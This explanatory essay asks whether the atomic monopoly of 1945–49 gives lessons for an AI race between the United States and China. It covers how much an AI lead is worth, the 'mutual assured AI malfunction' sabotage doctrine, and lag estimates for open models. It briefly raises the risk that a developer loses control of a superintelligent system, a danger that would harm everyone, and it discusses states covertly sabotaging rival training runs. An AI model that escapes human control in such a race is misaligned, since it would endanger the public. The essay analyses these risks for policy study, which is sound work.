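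In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, listed what a US national AI project would have to do: stay ahead of its rivals, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, keep control of the AI and stop its own leaders from abusing it. Failure at any one of these could be catastrophic. But private companies racing to superintelligence would face most of the same dangers, so the list is a better argument against building superintelligence soon than against letting the government build it.

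### Helping to bring about a takeover

People who say that AI needs a Manhattan Project may help to cause one. The Institute's report warns that overconfident claims about a government project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if other countries respond by starting their own. American officials could then cite those projects as proof that the United States had needed one all along.

The 1940s offer a precedent for racing because of a mistaken belief about a rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to see signing his letter to Roosevelt as his biggest regret. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because Chinese companies do make advanced models. But Americans could be wrong about whether the Chinese state has a single secret project to reach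 superintelligence first.

There is little sign of the effect so far. Two years after an official commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the US government still has none, and neither does China, judging by public evidence. Talk of a takeover might make one less likely. Workshop participants suggested that companies may cooperate voluntarily because they fear coercion, and a government that has their cooperation has less need to take them over.

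There is clearer evidence that the comparison has misled people than that it has driven them to act. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that it makes the control of nuclear weapons look too successful. Only nine countries have them today, whereas Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 would within a decade, but treaties are only part of the reason. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, Israel bombed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got the weapons anyway. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. People who want a central AI project because governments have managed the bomb well are relying on a record that includes a good deal of luck.

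The essay adds that the comparison hides differences between AI and the bomb, such as private ownership, that make AI harder to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and argues that basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed.

Policymakers and AI developers already compare advanced AI to the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*). John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has also used the nuclear analogy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. Scholars are unlikely to talk these people out of the comparison, so they may do more good by correcting the lessons drawn from it. *The Limits of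 the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) takes this approach, arguing that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the more urgent and difficult task is for governments to control it at home before they try to build international frameworks.

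## What a lead is worth: the atomic monopoly and AI

The case for racing China to superintelligence depends on how much the winner would gain. A lead would be worth almost any sacrifice if it gave the United States a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough to impose its will on all rivals, but much less if China caught up before the United States could do much with it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the New Mexico test of July 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949, and it gained surprisingly little from this monopoly.

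### Few bombs and few bombers

For most of the monopoly, the United States had hardly any bombs. The government declassified these stockpile figures decades later:

| Year | Atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The bombs were also hard to use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that in mid-1948 none was assembled, and that assembling one took 39 men more than two days. The Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, and these needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities.

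In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they did not think it alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

### Eastern Europe and Berlin

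James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, expected the bomb to strengthen his hand with Moscow. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and gave no ground on the main disputes. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Byrnes accepted a plan for international control in December, after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

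Over the next few years communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the United States and Britain supplied the city by air. The United States also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, when the airlift had clearly succeeded.

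The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the Berlin airlift's planes or invading Western Europe, but nobody can show that he would otherwise have done either. It did not let the United States decide who governed Poland. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over Poland would have been hard to believe, especially when the Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of Europe.

### Preventive war

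Some people thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly to prevent others from ending it. Leslie Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known for pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Scholars still argue about whether Russell wanted a war or only the threat of one.

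Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war, and in 1950 his advisers rejected it in writing. Many officials found the idea immoral. It was also impractical, because the United States had too few bombs and did not know where all the Soviet plants were. It did not seem urgent either, because in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month. Some of the loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

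### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for a system that would keep every country from having the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal completed a plan that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted. They believed inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a weapon. The agency would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

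The plan depended on openness and cooperation more than on punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in a history of it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, made it much tougher. He presented his version on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead", in a speech quoted by Williams (2005). He made three changes that mattered to Moscow:

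- No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment over atomic matters.
- Punishment would be immediate and could include an atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed or given up anything comparable.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the last change a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn, keeping its bombs.

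Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice killed it.

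Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American programme. A fairer plan might still have failed, since Stalin had already ordered his own bomb. That is hard to settle because historians know much less about Soviet thinking than American thinking.

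The monopoly made agreement harder. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until it had proof that nobody else was building any, and the Soviet Union would not stop building while it was behind. Hatz describes a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on that treaty because by then each could destroy the other.

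### Spies and uranium

In August 1945, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a greatly enlarged bomb programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had designs of their own but copied the American one for their first test, because they knew it worked. A common estimate is that spying saved them one or two years.

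Spies could not supply uranium, though. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But Soviet troops found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and the Soviet Union then opened or took over mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and its own territory, some of them worked by prisoners. Bush and Conant had been much more accurate in 1944, when they warned Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They assumed that competent scientists elsewhere would solve the same problems, with or without spies.

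The United States learned of the Soviet test from aircraft that collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, according to an article by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

The United States stayed ahead after its atomic monopoly ended. It had far more bombs than the Soviet Union for many years, and it tested a hydrogen bomb first, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later, catching up slightly faster than it had with the atomic bomb.

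### Why an AI lead might be worth more

An advanced AI system might help its owner build a better one, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, their owner would get ten years' progress in one. A small lead could then grow into a very large one before a rival reached the same point.

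They think such a lead could disable a rival's defences. AI might locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country needs to strike back after a nuclear attack, or make missile defence work. A nuclear power that lost its ability to retaliate would be almost as exposed as Japan was in 1945. They also describe a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact.

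*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) bases its argument more on manufacturing. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leading country could then quickly build enough weapons to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures.

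Another reason to expect more from an AI lead is that, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back, whereas nobody has identified a similar limit for AI.

The usual reply is that useful technologies spread, and that their effects take a long time to appear. The Modern War Institute's article cites Jeffrey Ding, who finds that electricity and similar technologies took years or decades to spread through economies, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than who invented them. The article also predicts that AI will help countries hide missiles as well as find them, because decoys and false signals would improve along with sensors. A decisive lead might therefore be brief and hard to recognise.

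The American stockpile supports this reply. The United States knew how to make an atomic bomb in 1945 but had only 13 bombs in 1947. Even if an AI system designed a missile defence in a week, its owner would still have to build and test it. The reply is weaker for cyberweapons, which need no factories, so a sudden advantage is most plausible there. The attacker would still have to hope that the victim's nuclear forces did not depend on the systems it had disabled.

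An AI lead would also be easier to lose to spies. A thief who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run it, whereas the Soviets couldn't build a bomb from the information Klaus Fuchs gave them until they had produced plutonium.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a country to keep a large AI lead, because they think its rivals would sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Their argument runs like this:

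1. A country learns that a rival is trying to build superintelligence.
2. It concludes that its survival is at risk whether the rival succeeds or not. A rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
3. It can disrupt the project fairly easily, because training depends on large data centres, power supplies and people.
4. The rival knows this, and expects to lose the project before it is finished.
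5. The rival therefore does not attempt it, or accepts inspections to show that it is doing something less dangerous.

A government could attack an AI developer in increasingly severe ways. It would begin by spying, and could then secretly damage the training process so that the model turned out disappointing and nobody knew why. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by burying its data centres, since construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

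They admit that to maintain such a standoff, governments would have to agree on which responses count as escalation, put data centres far from cities, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether it kept to the rules.

The first step is probably the weakest. The Modern War Institute's article points out that no filter paper will detect superintelligence, and that neither side is likely to know exactly when AI has begun to improve itself. Developers in both countries already say their models speed up their research, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about fully automated research, but a foreign spy might find it hard to tell when AI had gone from speeding up research to fully automating it.

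Mutual assured destruction also requires less of a government. A country with well-hidden missiles can wait until someone attacks it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, it would have to act first, on uncertain evidence, against a country that might have nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme even while it had a nuclear monopoly. It seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but held back. Israel's attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian programmes carried less risk because neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

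Secret sabotage is much less risky, and therefore a more believable threat, but it may achieve only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, destroyed Iranian centrifuges without ending Iran's enrichment of uranium. A developer with good backups could likewise resume training. A country that races ahead in AI can expect spying and sabotage, but that falls far short of a stable balance in which no country dares to race ahead.

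### Four, seven and forty-nine months

The gap between the best closed AI models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough measure of how long an AI lead lasts. Most of the leading open models are Chinese.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many tests into one index and found that open models were on average four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026. This estimate is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is better by more than statistical error. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

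*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It was more than seven months behind in the simulated attack, where it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not the best of its time. The simulated network had no defenders to respond to the attack.

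Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. The Decoder suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index does not show the widening gap that CAISI reports. However, *How far behind are open models*, a study by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make Epoch's four months nearly eight. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on hacking for the newer GLM-5.3. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a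 rival's answers.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models, a possible future lag | Up to 9 months |
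| Soviet Union, 1949 | First atomic bomb | 49 months |

The atomic monopoly lasted about four years, roughly twelve times as long as a four-month lag and seven times as long as a seven-month one. A follower can also do a lot of damage without catching up. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Why this is not the gap between governments

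These figures compare models that developers have released. They do not show what the American and Chinese governments can do, and the errors run in both directions:

- American companies do not always release their best models, and the US government may get to use them first. Its lead could be longer than the tests show.
- Chinese developers may also have unreleased models that are better than their open ones. China's lag could then be shorter.
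- A government with more chips can run more copies. Two countries with the same model could have very different numbers of automated hackers or researchers.
- An army that has an excellent model but uses it mainly for memos may gain less than one that has reorganised around an older model.
- A successful theft of model weights could remove most of the lag overnight.

Anyone with enough chips can run the best open model, so the models available to the Chinese armed forces should never be much further behind the leading ones than that model is.

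### The same delay at a faster pace

How much two models differ depends on both the lag in months and how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not work through problems step by step before answering. The table multiplies these rates by two lags and adds a hypothetical tenfold acceleration.

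| Rate of progress | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2 points | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 140 points a year (hypothetical) | 47 points | 82 points |

Epoch's measured gap was 8 points, more than the 4.7 that a four-month lag implies, mainly because four months is a low estimate of the lag. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The 47 points in the last row are more than the difference between the original GPT-4 of 2023 and GPT-5.5. The index may not mean much at such a scale, but the arithmetic shows how people can agree that China is a few months behind and disagree completely about whether that matters. At ten times today's speed, a four-month lead would contain 40 months of progress at today's rate, close to the 49 months that the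 atomic monopoly lasted.

A lead could also give its holder time to be careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and most seemed to want the largest lead possible. A country that thinks this way will never feel able to give up any of its lead for safety. Even if it were willing to, a lead of four to nine months would allow only one fairly short pause, because a rival that kept working would have caught up by the end of it.
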